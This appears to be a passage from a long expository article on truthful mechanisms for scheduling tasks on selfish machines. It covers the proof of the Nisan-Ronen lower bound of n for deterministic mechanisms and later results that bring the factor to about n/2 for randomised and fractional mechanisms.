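The cap limits how many tasks each machine gets, not their total hours, so it doesn't help when a few long tasks are mixed in with many short ones. Chawla and colleagues handle this by dividing the machines into two groups. The first group runs VCG on the tasks that at least one of its machines can do within a time limit, and the second group does the rest under the cap. If all the times are independent draws from one distribution with a monotone hazard rate, the factor is of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, or $(\log\log n)^2$ when there are at least $n \log n$ tasks. To set the limit, the buyer only needs to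 know the expected fastest time among a certain number of machines, which it could estimate from a few owners' reports. When there are at least $n \log n$ tasks and the distribution is continuous, plain VCG has a better guarantee, Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou's factor of 4, and doesn't need this estimate.

### When the buyer knows the distributions

A buyer who knows the distributions can design a mechanism around them, even when the machines differ. Daskalakis and Weinberg (2014), in *Bayesian Truthful Mechanisms for Job Scheduling from Bi-criterion Approximation Algorithms*, assume that each owner's type is an independent draw from a finite list with publicly known probabilities. They require honesty to be best only on average, and allow a tiny gain $\varepsilon$ from lying. A fast algorithm finds, with probability close to 1, a mechanism whose expected makespan is at most twice that of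 the best truthful mechanism, plus $\varepsilon$.

The result compares the mechanism with the best truthful mechanism, not with the best schedule. If the need for honest reports made even the best truthful mechanism's schedule five times as long as the best schedule, this mechanism's schedule could be ten times as long. The result is about computing time, and its factor of 2 matches that of the best known fast algorithm for public times.

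When the objective is a sum, a general procedure can convert any approximate algorithm into a mechanism that is truthful on average and nearly as good. The procedure only needs to run the algorithm on inputs it chooses, without knowing how the algorithm works. Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier proved in 2012 that no such general conversion exists for the makespan, as both Chawla and colleagues and Daskalakis and Weinberg report.

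Daskalakis and Weinberg avoid this by starting from an algorithm for a different problem, which is to minimise the makespan plus a charge $c_{ij}$, possibly negative, for each task $j$ assigned to machine $i$. The charges let the conversion account for the owners' incentives when choosing a schedule.

This problem is harder than ordinary scheduling. Negative charges can cancel almost all of the makespan, and when the best total is close to zero, even a small error is a huge multiple of it. Guaranteeing any finite factor is NP-hard. So they ask for a schedule $x$, with makespan $M(x)$ and total charges $C(x)$, that satisfies a weaker condition:

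$$\tfrac12 M(x) + C(x) \;\le\; \min_{x'} \big[M(x') + C(x')\big].$$

A method by Shmoys and Tardos finds such a schedule quickly. The factor of 2 in the final mechanism comes from using half the makespan in this condition.

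## The proof that deterministic mechanisms cannot beat a factor of n

VCG never takes more than $n$ times as long as the best schedule. In 1999 Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a smaller factor, however much computing power the buyer has. They proved only a lower bound of 2, which left the question open for three or more machines. Christodoulou and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2023, and the *Journal of the ACM* published the proof in 2026.

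### From 2 to n

In the 2001 version of their paper, Nisan and Ronen proved the full bound of $n$ for two restricted kinds of mechanism. In an *additive* mechanism, an owner's price for a set of tasks is the sum of its prices for the individual tasks. In a *local* mechanism, the price for a set depends only on the times the other owners report for the tasks in that set. VCG is both additive and local.

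*Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* cites two more results of this kind. Mu'alem and Schapira proved the bound of $n$ for *strongly monotone* mechanisms, in which an owner's report can't move tasks between the other machines without changing the owner's own tasks. Ashlagi, Dobzinski and Lavi proved it in 2009 for *anonymous* mechanisms, in which two owners who swapped reports would also swap tasks.

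Without such restrictions, progress was slow. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali raised the lower bound from 2 to 2.41 in 2007, and Koutsoupias and Vidali raised it to 2.61 the same year. Nobody improved on that until 2020, when Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças reached 2.755 and Dobzinski and Shaulker reached 3. Even a bound of 3 did not rule out a mechanism that takes at most three times as long as necessary on a thousand machines.

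*On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture for submodular valuations* gives the first bound that grows with the number of machines. The bound is of order $\sqrt n$ and applies to a harder version of the problem, in which a machine's time for several tasks need not be the sum of its times for each. In 2021 Christodoulou and colleagues proved a bound of $1 + \sqrt{n-1}$ for the standard problem, which is 4 for 10 machines and about 32.6 for 1,000.

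### Stars with many parallel tasks

No general characterisation is known for three or more machines, so the 2021 proof uses inputs in which only two machines can do each task in a reasonable time. Any other machine would take so long that a mechanism with a ratio of at most $n$ would never give it the task. As before, a dot stands for a machine and a line for a task, but now many lines may join the same two dots. We call the tasks these lines stand for *parallel*.

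The inputs in the 2021 paper are stars, in which one machine, the root, shares many tasks with each of the other machines, the leaves. At first every task takes 1 hour on its leaf and no time on the root. Suppose there are ten machines, and the root's time for one or more tasks then rises to 20 minutes.

- If some task goes to its leaf when it is the only one that takes the root 20 minutes, the project takes 1 hour and could have taken 20 minutes.
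- If there is no such task, the root keeps some set of nine tasks, one from each leaf, even when each of them takes it 20 minutes. The root then works for 3 hours, and the leaves could have finished in 1.

The ratio is 3 in both cases, or $\sqrt{n-1}$ in general, and a refinement of the argument raises it to $1+\sqrt{n-1}$. The hard part is showing that the set of nine tasks exists.

Star-shaped inputs can't give a higher bound than this. With ten machines, a buyer who knows which machine is the root can minimise a weighted sum that multiplies the root's times by three. The root then gets a task only if the leaf would take at least three times as long. Let the best schedule take $M$ hours.

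Tasks that the best schedule also gives to the root take it at most $M$ hours. Tasks that the best schedule gives to the leaves instead take the root at most $M/3$ hours per leaf, or $3M$ hours for nine leaves, so its load is at most $4M$. Tasks that the best schedule also gives to a leaf take that leaf at most $M$ hours. The leaf's other tasks would take the root at most $M$ hours and take the leaf at most three times as long, so its load is also at most $4M$. This factor of 4 equals $1 + \sqrt{n-1}$.

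The buyer achieves it by giving less work to the root and more to the leaves. To reach a factor of $n$, the 2023 proof uses inputs in which any machine could be the root.

### Boundary functions

In these inputs, every pair of machines shares many parallel tasks. Each task takes no time on one of its two machines and up to an hour on the other, so the best makespan is zero. The proof then changes the times of a few tasks, and the remaining tasks still add nothing to the best makespan.

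Suppose machines $i$ and $j$ share a task, and the times of all other tasks are fixed. By weak monotonicity, machine $i$ gets the task if its own time is below some threshold and loses it if its time is above. The threshold depends on machine $j$'s time $x$ for the task, so we write it as $\psi_{ij}(x)$, where $\psi_{ij}$ is the task's *boundary function*. Under VCG, $\psi_{ij}(x) = x$. If the buyer counts machine $i$'s times double, $\psi_{ij}(x) = x/2$.

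A boundary function never falls as $x$ rises, because machine $j$ can't gain a task by becoming slower at it. The functions $\psi_{ij}$ and $\psi_{ji}$ describe the same dividing line from its two sides, so each is the inverse of the other. If the mechanism's ratio is below $n$, then $\psi_{ij}(x) < nx$. Otherwise machine $i$ could spend about $nx$ hours on a task that machine $j$ could do in $x$ hours, while all other tasks take no time.

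The proof depends on finding a star that consists of a root $i$ and one task for each of the other machines. Each task takes no time on the root and about $z$ hours on its leaf, where $z$ is the same for every task. The star must have two properties.

- It is *nice* if its boundary values $\psi_{ij}(z)$ add up to at least $(n-1)z$, or very nearly.
- It is a *box* if the root keeps all $n-1$ tasks when its times for them rise together to just below their boundary values.

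If a star is both nice and a box, the root ends up with about $(n-1)z$ hours of work that the leaves could finish in $z$ hours. A nice star may fail to be a box, because a boundary value only describes what happens when the root's time for one task rises and its other times stay at zero. Whether the star is a box depends on what happens when the root's times for several tasks rise at once.

### Why some star is nice

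Suppose there are four machines and the buyer counts machine 1's times double. With machine 1 as the root, the boundary values are $z/2$ each and total $1.5z$, half of the $3z$ required for a nice star. With machine 2 as the root, the boundary value is $2z$ for the task it shares with machine 1 and $z$ for each of the other two, for a total of $4z$. Counting machine 1's times double makes the buyer give more tasks to the other machines.

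If the boundary functions are curved, a star may be nice for some values of $z$ and not for others. An earlier example gave a task to machine 1 whenever $t_1^2 < t_2$, so that $\psi_{12}(x) = \sqrt x$ and $\psi_{21}(x) = x^2$. With only these two machines, there are two possible stars, each with one task. At least one of them is nice if the two boundary values add up to $2z$ or more. The sum is about 0.957 at $z = 1/2$, which is less than $2z = 1$, and 0.5625 at $z = 1/4$, which is more than $2z = 0.5$. The shortfalls and excesses balance over the range from 0 to 1, because the areas under the two curves are $2/3$ and $1/3$, which add up to 1, the area under the line $2z$.

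The two areas always add up to at least 1. Draw a square with sides of length 1 and put machine $i$'s time on one axis and machine $j$'s time on the other. The boundary divides the square into a part where machine $i$ gets the task and a part where machine $j$ gets it. The area under $\psi_{ij}$ covers the first part and the area under $\psi_{ji}$ covers the second, so

$$\int_0^1 \psi_{ij}(x)\,dx + \int_0^1 \psi_{ji}(x)\,dx \;\ge\; 1.$$

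This is a case of Young's inequality.

Now suppose for a moment that all the parallel tasks between two machines have the same boundary function. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of machines, so the areas for all pairs add up to at least $n(n-1)/2$. If no star were nice, then for every root $i$ and every $z$ between 0 and 1 we would have

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \psi_{ij}(z) < (n-1)z.$$

The areas on the left would then add up to less than $(n-1)/2$ for each root, and to less than $n(n-1)/2$ for all $n$ roots. This contradicts the first total, so some root and some $z$ give a nice star. ∎

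In a real mechanism, parallel tasks may have different boundary functions, and these functions may change when the times of other tasks change. Christodoulou and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

1. They choose the times at random. Each task takes no time on one of its two machines, which they pick by chance, and a random multiple of some small $\varepsilon$ on the other.
2. They round every boundary value down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$. Because $\psi_{ij}(x) < nx$, only finitely many rounded functions are possible, so among enough parallel tasks, many must share the same one.
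3. They show that a task's boundary function doesn't depend on the times of the tasks parallel to it. The random times therefore tell us nothing about the functions, and a large group of tasks with the same rounded function will almost certainly include every possible time, with the zero on either machine.

The third step uses the known list of truthful mechanisms for two machines and two tasks. If we fix all the times except those of two parallel tasks, we get a mechanism of this kind. Every other task takes no time on one of its machines, so only these two tasks can add to the best makespan, and an affine maximizer that isn't task-independent would again have no finite ratio. The mechanism must therefore be task-independent, so the times of one task can't affect the boundary function of the other.

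This argument can fail where a boundary function jumps. An increasing function has only countably many jumps, so shifting every non-zero time by a tiny random amount avoids all of them with probability 1.

The result is the *Nice Multi-Star Theorem*. For every deterministic truthful mechanism with a bounded ratio, and every number $q$, there is an input in which some root shares $q$ suitable tasks with each of the other machines. Every star made from these tasks is nice, with the same $z$.

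### Why some of these stars are boxes

The root's price list determines whether a star is a box. The owner keeps all the tasks as long as no set of them takes more time than the payment it would lose by giving up that set. The star is therefore a box if, for every set of its tasks, this loss is at least the sum of the tasks' boundary values. Under VCG, the loss equals that sum.

The Hybrid Mechanism, which minimises the root's total time plus the longest leaf time, shows how a nice star can fail to be a box. Suppose there are three leaves, each of which needs 1 hour for its task. If the root's time for one task rises while its other times stay at zero, the root keeps that task until its time reaches 1 hour. All three boundary values are therefore 1, so the star is nice. But if all three of the root's times rise to 0.9 hours, the sum is 2.7 if the root keeps the tasks and 1 if the leaves do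 them. The root therefore loses all three tasks, and the project takes 1 hour.

The same rule stops being truthful if a leaf has two tasks. Suppose the rule uses each leaf's total load in place of its single time, and another leaf is busy for 10 hours in any case. Leaf 1 shares two tasks with the root. The root needs far too long for the first task and 3 hours for the second.

| Leaf 1's time for its first task, for its second | Score if leaf 1 does both | Score if the root does the second | Who does the second task |
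|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8 | **10** | 13 | Leaf 1 |
| 10, 4 | 14 | **13** | The root |

Leaf 1 gets the second task when the task would take it 8 hours, but not when it would take only 4. This violates weak monotonicity for the same reason the min-max rule does.

The *Box Theorem* shows that parallel tasks have a similar effect on every deterministic truthful mechanism with a ratio of at most $n$. If a root shares enough parallel tasks with each leaf, and each task takes no time on the root and about $z$ hours on its leaf, then at least one star made from these tasks is a box. The proof also shows that the probability that a random star is a box approaches 1 as the number of parallel tasks grows.

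The proof adds one leaf at a time. A star with a single leaf is a box by the definition of a boundary value. Suppose a star has $k$ leaves and every smaller star in it is a box. If the root gives up fewer than $k$ tasks, it then loses at least the sum of those tasks' boundary values. The full star can fail to be a box only if the loss $c$ from giving up all $k$ tasks is less than the sum of all $k$ boundary values. If it does fail, and the root's times are close to their boundary values, the root keeps every task when the times add up to less than $c$ and loses every task when they add up to more.

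To show that such failures are rare, Christodoulou and colleagues take the star's last task, $p$, and a random task $p'$ parallel to it. They again fix everything else and look at the two-machine, two-task mechanism that remains. This time the root's other times are close to their boundary values, so the best makespan is no longer zero, and an affine maximizer need not have an infinite ratio. There are two main cases.

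**The mechanism is task-independent.** The root's threshold for $p$ is $c$ minus the sum of its other times, so it falls by one hour for every hour we add to those times. This can happen only if the root keeps or loses the other tasks together with $p$. Suppose we raise the root's time for $p'$ to just below its boundary value. This doesn't affect the threshold for $p$, so if $p$ takes the root no time, the root still keeps all the other tasks, and it keeps $p'$ as well. The star with $p'$ in place of $p$ is therefore a box.

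**If the mechanism is an affine maximizer**, the threshold for $p$ is a linear function of the leaf's time for $p$, so $c$ falls as the leaf becomes faster. Suppose the star has three tasks with boundary values of 1, and $c$ is 2.5. If $c$ falls as fast as the leaf's time, cutting that time from 1 hour to 0.4 hours lowers $c$ to 1.9. If $p$ takes the root no time, the root now loses the other two tasks once their times add up to 1.9, although each has a boundary value of 1, so those two tasks are no longer a box. But the proof has already shown that the smaller stars stay boxes for a whole range of the leaf's times for $p$, so this case can't arise.

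There is also a looser kind of affine maximizer, whose thresholds are not always linear. The proof shows that only a small share of the parallel tasks can behave this way. So if a star isn't a box but all its smaller stars are, replacing its last task with a random parallel one almost always produces a box.

With two leaves, the second case needs a different argument, because lowering $c$ can only shorten the range of times at which the root keeps the one remaining task, and a single task is always a box. Christodoulou and colleagues take two tasks from each leaf and vary the times of both leaves. They find that at least one of the four pairs with one task from each leaf must be a box. A theorem about graphs then implies that if each leaf has $\ell$ tasks, a random pair fails to be a box with probability at most $2/\sqrt{\ell}$. With 10,000 tasks per leaf, this is at most 2%.

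Each additional leaf multiplies the chance of failure by a large factor, so the proof has to start with a tiny chance. For four machines, its formula requires more than $10^{39}$ parallel tasks between the root and each leaf. The proof still works with so many tasks, because a single bad input of any size is enough to prove a lower bound.

### The extra task

Together, the two theorems give a star that is both nice and a box, and therefore a ratio close to $n - 1$. The ratio rises to $n$ after adding one more task, which only the root can do and which at first takes no time.

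Suppose the root's times for the star's tasks are just below their boundary values, so that the root has all of them. Its time for the extra task then rises to $z$, and its times for the star's tasks fall very slightly. The root does the extra task both before and after this change, so that task contributes nothing to the sum in weak monotonicity. The root's times for its other tasks are all lower, so it keeps them all.

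With four machines, $z = 1$ and boundary values of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the times look like this.

| | Extra task | Task shared with machine 2 | Task shared with machine 3 | Task shared with machine 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 (the root) | 1 | just under 1.5 | just under 1 | just under 0.5 |
| The other machine | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mechanism gives all four tasks to machine 1, so the project takes almost 4 hours. If machine 1 did only the extra task and each of the other machines did the task it shares with machine 1, the project would take 1 hour. Under VCG all the boundary values would be 1, and this would be the bad case from the previous section.

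The proof keeps track of how much each approximation costs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance in the definition of a nice star and $\delta$ the gap that the definition of a box leaves below each boundary value. The root's load is then at least

$$z + (1 - 3\varepsilon)(n-1)z - 2(n-1)\delta,$$

and the best makespan is at most $(1+\varepsilon)z$. With four machines, $z = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the load is at least 3.904 and the ratio at least 3.87. If both tolerances are ten times smaller, the ratio is at least 3.99. It approaches $n$ as they approach zero. ∎

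### What the theorem covers

The proof uses only the fact that the mechanism is weakly monotone, so the bound holds for every payment rule and any amount of computing time. We can also state the bound without mentioning owners or payments: no weakly monotone way of assigning tasks has a ratio below $n$.

The bound describes the worst case over all inputs with any number of tasks, and smaller problems can be easier. With only $m < n$ tasks, VCG's ratio is at most $m$, because no task's fastest time can exceed the best makespan. Knowing that only two machines can do each task doesn't help the buyer if many tasks may share the same two machines. The factors of 2 for stars and 4 for trees apply when no two tasks share the same pair of machines.

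The theorem also requires that honesty be a dominant strategy and that payments depend only on reports, so it doesn't limit a buyer who times the work before paying or who only needs honesty to be best on average.

Finally, the proof requires the mechanism to be deterministic. It repeatedly uses the list of truthful mechanisms for two machines and two tasks, and Christodoulou and colleagues noted in 2023 that no good list existed for mechanisms that can split a task between machines.

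## Random choice and split tasks: the factor falls to about half of n

The bound of $n$ applies to buyers who don't choose at random. In the earlier two-task example, each of two machines needs 1 hour for task A, and the one that gets A turns out to be the only one that can do B, which takes it another hour. If the buyer instead tosses a coin for A, the project takes 1 or 2 hours with equal chance, whichever machine has to do B, so it takes 1.5 hours on average instead of 2.

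We now measure a mechanism by the ratio of its expected makespan to the best possible makespan, on the worst input. For about 25 years nobody could rule out a randomised truthful mechanism whose ratio stayed constant as the number of machines grew. The best lower bound, by Mu'alem and Schapira, was $2 - 1/n$. Several papers from September and November 2026 settled the question by showing that randomisation can lower the ratio from $n$ to about $n/2$, but no further when there are many machines.

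### Two meanings of truthful

A randomised mechanism is *universally truthful* if the buyer draws a deterministic truthful mechanism at random, without looking at the reports, and then runs it. Honesty is then best for an owner even if it knows which mechanism was drawn. A mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if honesty maximises an owner's expected utility over the mechanism's random choices, whatever the other owners report.

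Suppose a buyer holds a lottery for owners who report a cost below 10. Each of these owners gets the task with probability one half and receives 5 whether or not it gets the task. An owner with a cost of 8 expects to spend 4, so it gains 1 on average by reporting honestly. If it knew that it was about to draw the task, it would expect to lose 3 and would rather report 11. The lottery is therefore truthful in expectation but not universally truthful.

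The buyer could toss the coin first and offer 10 for the task on heads and nothing on tails. The owner's chance of getting the task and its expected payment are the same as before, but now honesty is best whichever way the coin lands. Every universally truthful mechanism is also truthful in expectation, because if honesty is best for the owner under every random outcome, it is also best on average. The converse is false, so the class of mechanisms that are truthful in expectation is larger, and a lower bound for it is a stronger result.

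### Tossing a coin when two machines are close

Nisan and Ronen gave the first randomised mechanism for scheduling, for two machines. For each task, the buyer tosses a coin to decide which machine to favour. The favoured machine gets the task if its reported time is at most 4/3 of the other machine's, and its owner is paid 4/3 of the other machine's reported time. Otherwise the other machine gets the task, and its owner is paid 3/4 of the favoured machine's reported time. For any outcome of the coin tosses, this is a weighted version of VCG on each task, so the mechanism is universally truthful.

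In the running example, machine 1 needs 10 hours for each of two tasks and machine 2 needs 11. The times are close, so a coin toss decides which machine gets each task. The project takes 20, 11, 11 or 22 hours with equal chance, for an average of 16, compared with 20 under VCG.

For a bias of $\beta$ in place of 4/3, two inputs show what the buyer has to balance.

| | Task A | Task B | Expected makespan | Best makespan |
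|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times just close enough for a coin toss | 1 and $\beta$ | $\beta$ and 1 | $\tfrac34(1+\beta)$ | 1 |
| Times just too far apart | 1 and just over $\beta$ | $1/\beta$ and just over 1 | $1 + 1/\beta$ | just over 1 |

Each cell under a task gives machine 1's time and then machine 2's. In the upper row, the four equally likely allocations take $1$, $\beta$, $1+\beta$ and $1+\beta$ hours. In the lower row, the buyer always gives both tasks to machine 1. A larger bias makes the upper row worse and the lower row better, and both expected makespans equal $7/4$ at $\beta = 4/3$.

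Nisan and Ronen prove that no input is worse than this. They merge and adjust the tasks of an arbitrary input in ways that never lower the ratio, until at most four tasks remain, and then check three cases. Their first analysis gave 1.823, and Daniel Lehmann found the sharper case analysis that gives $7/4$. Mu'alem and Schapira extended the idea to $n$ machines, with a factor of $0.875n$, and Lu and Yu improved the factor to about $0.837n$ in 2008.

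### Splitting tasks

*Fractional mechanisms*, which use no chance but may split a task, help show how far randomisation can go. Machine $i$ gets a share $x_{ij}$ of task $j$, the shares of each task add up to 1, and a machine that does 30% of a task bears 30% of its cost.

Any mechanism that is truthful in expectation gives us a fractional one. Let $x_{ij}$ be the probability that machine $i$ gets task $j$, and let $P_i$ be the owner's expected payment. An owner's expected utility is

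$$P_i - \sum_j t_{ij}\, x_{ij},$$

which is exactly its utility in the fractional mechanism. This holds for every report it could make, so if no lie raises its expected utility in the randomised mechanism, no lie pays in the fractional one.

The makespan can only fall in the conversion. Machine $i$'s load in the fractional mechanism is its expected load $\mathbb{E}[L_i]$ in the randomised one, and

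$$\max_i \mathbb{E}[L_i] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i L_i\big].$$

In the running example, the biased rule gives each machine half of each task on average. The expected loads are 10 and 11, so the fractional makespan is 11, while the expected makespan under the coin tosses is 16.

If no truthful fractional mechanism can guarantee a certain ratio to the best schedule of whole tasks, then no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee it either. Lower bounds are therefore easier to prove, because the proof can ignore correlations between the random choices for different tasks.

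### Shares that fall with the square of the time

In 2007 Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács found a truthful fractional mechanism with ratio $(n+1)/2$. Its shares are inversely proportional to the squares of the reported times:

$$x_{ij} = \frac{1/t_{ij}^2}{\sum_k 1/t_{kj}^2}.$$

In the running example, machine 1 gets $121/221$ of each task, about 55%, and machine 2 gets the rest. Their loads are 10.95 and 9.95 hours.

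Each share depends only on the times for that task and falls as the owner's reported time rises, so the payments for agents with one private number can be applied to each task separately. An honest owner's profit on a task is again an area under a curve, in this case its share curve to the right of its reported time. With two machines, an owner with time $t$ facing a rival with time $s$ makes a profit of $s \arctan(s/t)$ on the task. Owner 1 in the running example receives 14.64 per task, of which 5.48 covers its cost and 9.16 is profit.

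The proof of the ratio takes a few lines. Let the best schedule take $M$ hours and look at machine $i$. The tasks that the best schedule also gives to machine $i$ contribute at most $M$ hours to its load. Now take a task $j$ that the best schedule gives to another machine $s$. Leaving the remaining machines out of the denominator can only raise machine $i$'s share, so its work on the task is at most

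$$t_{ij}\cdot\frac{t_{sj}^2}{t_{ij}^2 + t_{sj}^2} \;\le\; \frac{t_{sj}}{2},$$

because $2\,t_{ij}t_{sj} \le t_{ij}^2 + t_{sj}^2$. Machine $s$ spends at most $M$ hours on its tasks in the best schedule, so all of them together add at most $M/2$ to machine $i$'s load. There are $n-1$ other machines, and the load is at most $M + (n-1)M/2 = \tfrac{n+1}{2}M$. ∎

If the square were replaced by a power $p$, a machine that needs $r$ hours for a task, against a rival that needs 1 hour, would work $r/(1+r^p)$ hours. This equals $1/2$ at $r = 1$ for every $p$, but $1/2$ is the maximum only when $p = 2$. At $p = 3$ the maximum is about 0.53, near $r = 0.79$, and at $p = 1$ the hours approach 1 as $r$ grows.

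### Whole tasks again

A buyer who cannot split tasks can assign each one at random, using the shares as probabilities. Each machine's expected load is then at most $\tfrac{n+1}{2}M$, but the expected makespan may be higher, because in any given draw some machine is likely to get more than its expected load.

In September 2026, Anastasiadis and colleagues gave a universally truthful mechanism of this kind. For each task, the buyer considers only machines whose time is at most twice the fastest time. The buyer then draws a random number $E_i$ from the exponential distribution for each of these machines and gives the task to the one with the smallest $E_i\,t_{ij}^2$. By a standard property of the exponential distribution, machine $i$ gets the task with probability proportional to $1/t_{ij}^2$.

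Once the random numbers are fixed, the rule is deterministic and a lower report can only help an owner win, so the buyer can pay each winner the highest time it could have reported and still won. In the running example, suppose the numbers for task A are 0.9 for machine 1 and 0.6 for machine 2. The scores are $0.9 \times 100 = 90$ and $0.6 \times 121 = 72.6$, so machine 2 does A. The buyer pays its owner $\sqrt{90/0.6} \approx 12.25$, the highest number of hours it could have reported and still won.

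The buyer makes the draws for different tasks independently, and no task can add more than $2M$ to a load. The chance that a given machine exceeds $\tfrac{n+1}{2}M$ by more than $qM$ is therefore at most $e^{-q^2/2n}$. Choosing $q = 2\sqrt{n\ln n}$ gives an expected makespan of at most

$$\Big(\frac{n+1}{2} + 2\sqrt{n \ln n} + 2\Big) M.$$

For 1,000 machines the factor is about 669, compared with 1,000 for VCG and 837 for the previous best universally truthful mechanism. The extra terms matter when there are few machines, and the guarantee is better than VCG's only with 80 or more machines. As $n$ grows, the extra terms become negligible next to $n/2$, so theorists write the factor as $n/2 + o(n)$.

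### A star with one busy root

The star from the deterministic proof, in which the root also has a task of its own, shows why half of $n$ is a natural limit here. Suppose the root's own task takes 1 hour, and each of the $n-1$ tasks it shares with the leaves takes 1 hour on either machine. The best schedule gives the shared tasks to the leaves and takes 1 hour.

Suppose a mechanism assigns each task without regard to the others. Take every pair of machines, and give the pair a task that needs 1 hour on either of them. Their two shares of this task add up to 1. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the shares of all $n$ machines add up to $n(n-1)/2$, and some machine's shares add up to at least $(n-1)/2$. Make that machine the root. Its load is at least

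$$1 + \frac{n-1}{2} = \frac{n+1}{2},$$

when the optimum is 1. With four machines, the root works for at least 2.5 hours on average.

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved this bound for fractional mechanisms that treat tasks separately, as did Lu and Yu. A general mechanism can use more information. As Li points out, a buyer can't tell the root from the leaf by the times for a single shared task, but can by looking at the whole star. The buyer can then leave the shared tasks to the leaves. To prove the bound in general, one has to show that truthfulness prevents the buyer from using this information.

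### The September bound

In the same September paper, Anastasiadis and colleagues proved the first lower bound for randomised mechanisms that grows with $n$. They showed that a universally truthful mechanism has a ratio of at least

$$\Big(\frac32 - \sqrt2\Big)(n-1) \approx 0.086\,(n-1),$$

or about 8.5 for 100 machines. They used Yao's principle, a tool named after the computer scientist Andrew Yao. If every deterministic mechanism does badly on average against some random input, then every random mixture of deterministic mechanisms does equally badly on at least one fixed input. Their random inputs have many parallel tasks between every pair of machines, as in the proof of the deterministic bound, and they reused that proof's Box Theorem. They had to extend it first, because a mixture may include mechanisms that are individually much worse than VCG.

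The result covers mechanisms that draw at random from a list of deterministic truthful mechanisms, each with a positive probability. It does not cover continuous draws, such as the exponential numbers in their own mechanism, though they expected the argument to extend to these. It also does not cover mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation, because these need not be mixtures of deterministic truthful mechanisms.

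### Making the tasks nearly separate

Three papers in November 2026 each proved that no mechanism that is truthful in expectation has a ratio below $(n+1)/2$. They are the second paper by Anastasiadis and colleagues, the paper by Li, and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*. AI contributed to at least two of the proofs. Li states that ChatGPT discovered the main proof in the paper. Anastasiadis and colleagues wrote their September paper without AI, but developed the new argument in discussions with AI models, principally ChatGPT 6.

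All three proofs replace the given mechanism with one that has nearly the same ratio or a better one, and in which tasks influence each other much less. They start from *free* tasks, which at least one machine can do in no time. Adding free tasks to an input doesn't change its best makespan. The buyer can therefore add some, run the mechanism, ignore how it assigns them and adjust the payments, and the new mechanism is still truthful with the same guarantee. The guarantee holds for any number of tasks, so the buyer can add as many as it likes.

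Anastasiadis and colleagues average the mechanism over every number of free copies from $K$ to $2K$. If $K$ is 1,000, one more copy shifts the range from 1,000–2,000 to 1,001–2,001. The two averages have all but one of their 1,001 terms in common, so no share can change by more than about 0.001. As $K$ grows, they obtain a mechanism in which a free task has no influence on the others. Li and *Tight Analysis* get the same property from the Markov–Kakutani fixed-point theorem, which yields a mechanism that no added free task changes.

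The next step uses the incentives of several machines at once. Take two machines and two tasks, A and B. Let machine 1's times be $x_A$ and $x_B$ and machine 2's be $y_A$ and $y_B$. Let $V_1(x_A, x_B)$ be the amount by which owner 1's utility falls when its times rise from zero to these values. Truthfulness implies that $V_1$ rises with $x_A$ at a rate equal to machine 1's share of A. Now define the interaction

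$$I_1 = V_1(x_A, x_B) - V_1(x_A, 0) - V_1(0, x_B),$$

and define $I_2$ in the same way for machine 2. If $I_1$ is always zero, machine 1's share of A doesn't depend on its time for B.

The two machines' shares of A add up to 1. They also add up to 1 when B is free, and by the previous step it doesn't matter which of the two machines can do B in no time. Subtracting gives

$$\frac{\partial I_1}{\partial x_A} + \frac{\partial I_2}{\partial y_A} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial I_1}{\partial x_B} + \frac{\partial I_2}{\partial y_B} = 0.$$

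To solve these equations, multiply both by $e^{-\alpha x_A - \beta x_B - \gamma y_A - \delta y_B}$, for positive rates $\alpha, \beta, \gamma, \delta$, and integrate over all times. This is a Laplace transform, and it turns each derivative into a multiplication by the matching rate. No boundary terms appear, because $I_1$ is zero when $x_A$ or $x_B$ is, and $I_2$ is zero when $y_A$ or $y_B$ is. Writing $\hat I_1$ and $\hat I_2$ for the transforms, we get

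$$\alpha \hat I_1 + \gamma \hat I_2 = 0, \qquad \beta \hat I_1 + \delta \hat I_2 = 0.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and the other rates equal to 1, the equations are $\hat I_1 + \hat I_2 = 0$ and $2\hat I_1 + \hat I_2 = 0$, so both transforms are zero. The same happens for almost all rates, and therefore, by continuity, for all of them. A function whose transform is always zero is itself zero almost everywhere, so the interactions vanish. ∎

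For this purpose, the deterministic proof used the known list of truthful mechanisms for two machines and two tasks. The Laplace argument works without such a list and allows split tasks.

### Three ways to reach the star

With more than two machines, some interactions can survive, and the three proofs deal with them differently.

Anastasiadis and colleagues apply the two-task argument to tasks that share the same pair of machines. Their star has $\ell$ parallel tasks between the root and each leaf, and one task per leaf belongs to the final star. The root's utility is additive within each group of $\ell$ tasks, but tasks on different leaves may still interact. Because the utility is additive and symmetric across parallel tasks, the root's utility on the final star equals its average utility in a lottery where each group's times all rise together with probability $1/\ell$ and otherwise all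 stay at zero.

Two groups rarely rise at once in this lottery, so interactions between leaves have little weight. The root keeps at least a fraction $(1 - 1/\ell)^{n-2}$ of what it would keep if the tasks were separate. With 10 machines and 1,000 parallel tasks per leaf, this bound is 99.2%. The proof then uses weak monotonicity to add the root's own task without reducing the root's total share, as in the deterministic proof.

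Li works with all $n$ machines at once. For each group of tasks, the interaction among them gives one unknown transform per machine and one equation per task. If the group has $n$ or more tasks, the equations force every unknown to be zero, so interactions involve at most $n-1$ tasks. With three machines, for example, the chance that machine 1 gets task A is its chance when A is alone, plus a separate correction for each of the other tasks.

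Li then shows that the remaining corrections are zero by adding more tasks. Suppose each extra task, drawn at random from some range, raised machine 1's chance of getting A by 0.01 on average. With 1,000 extra tasks, the chance would rise by 10, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The average correction must therefore be zero for every range, so the correction itself is zero. For more machines, the chance is a polynomial in the number of added tasks, and a polynomial that stays between 0 and 1 for any number of tasks is constant. So each task's probabilities in the star are the same as when the task is alone.

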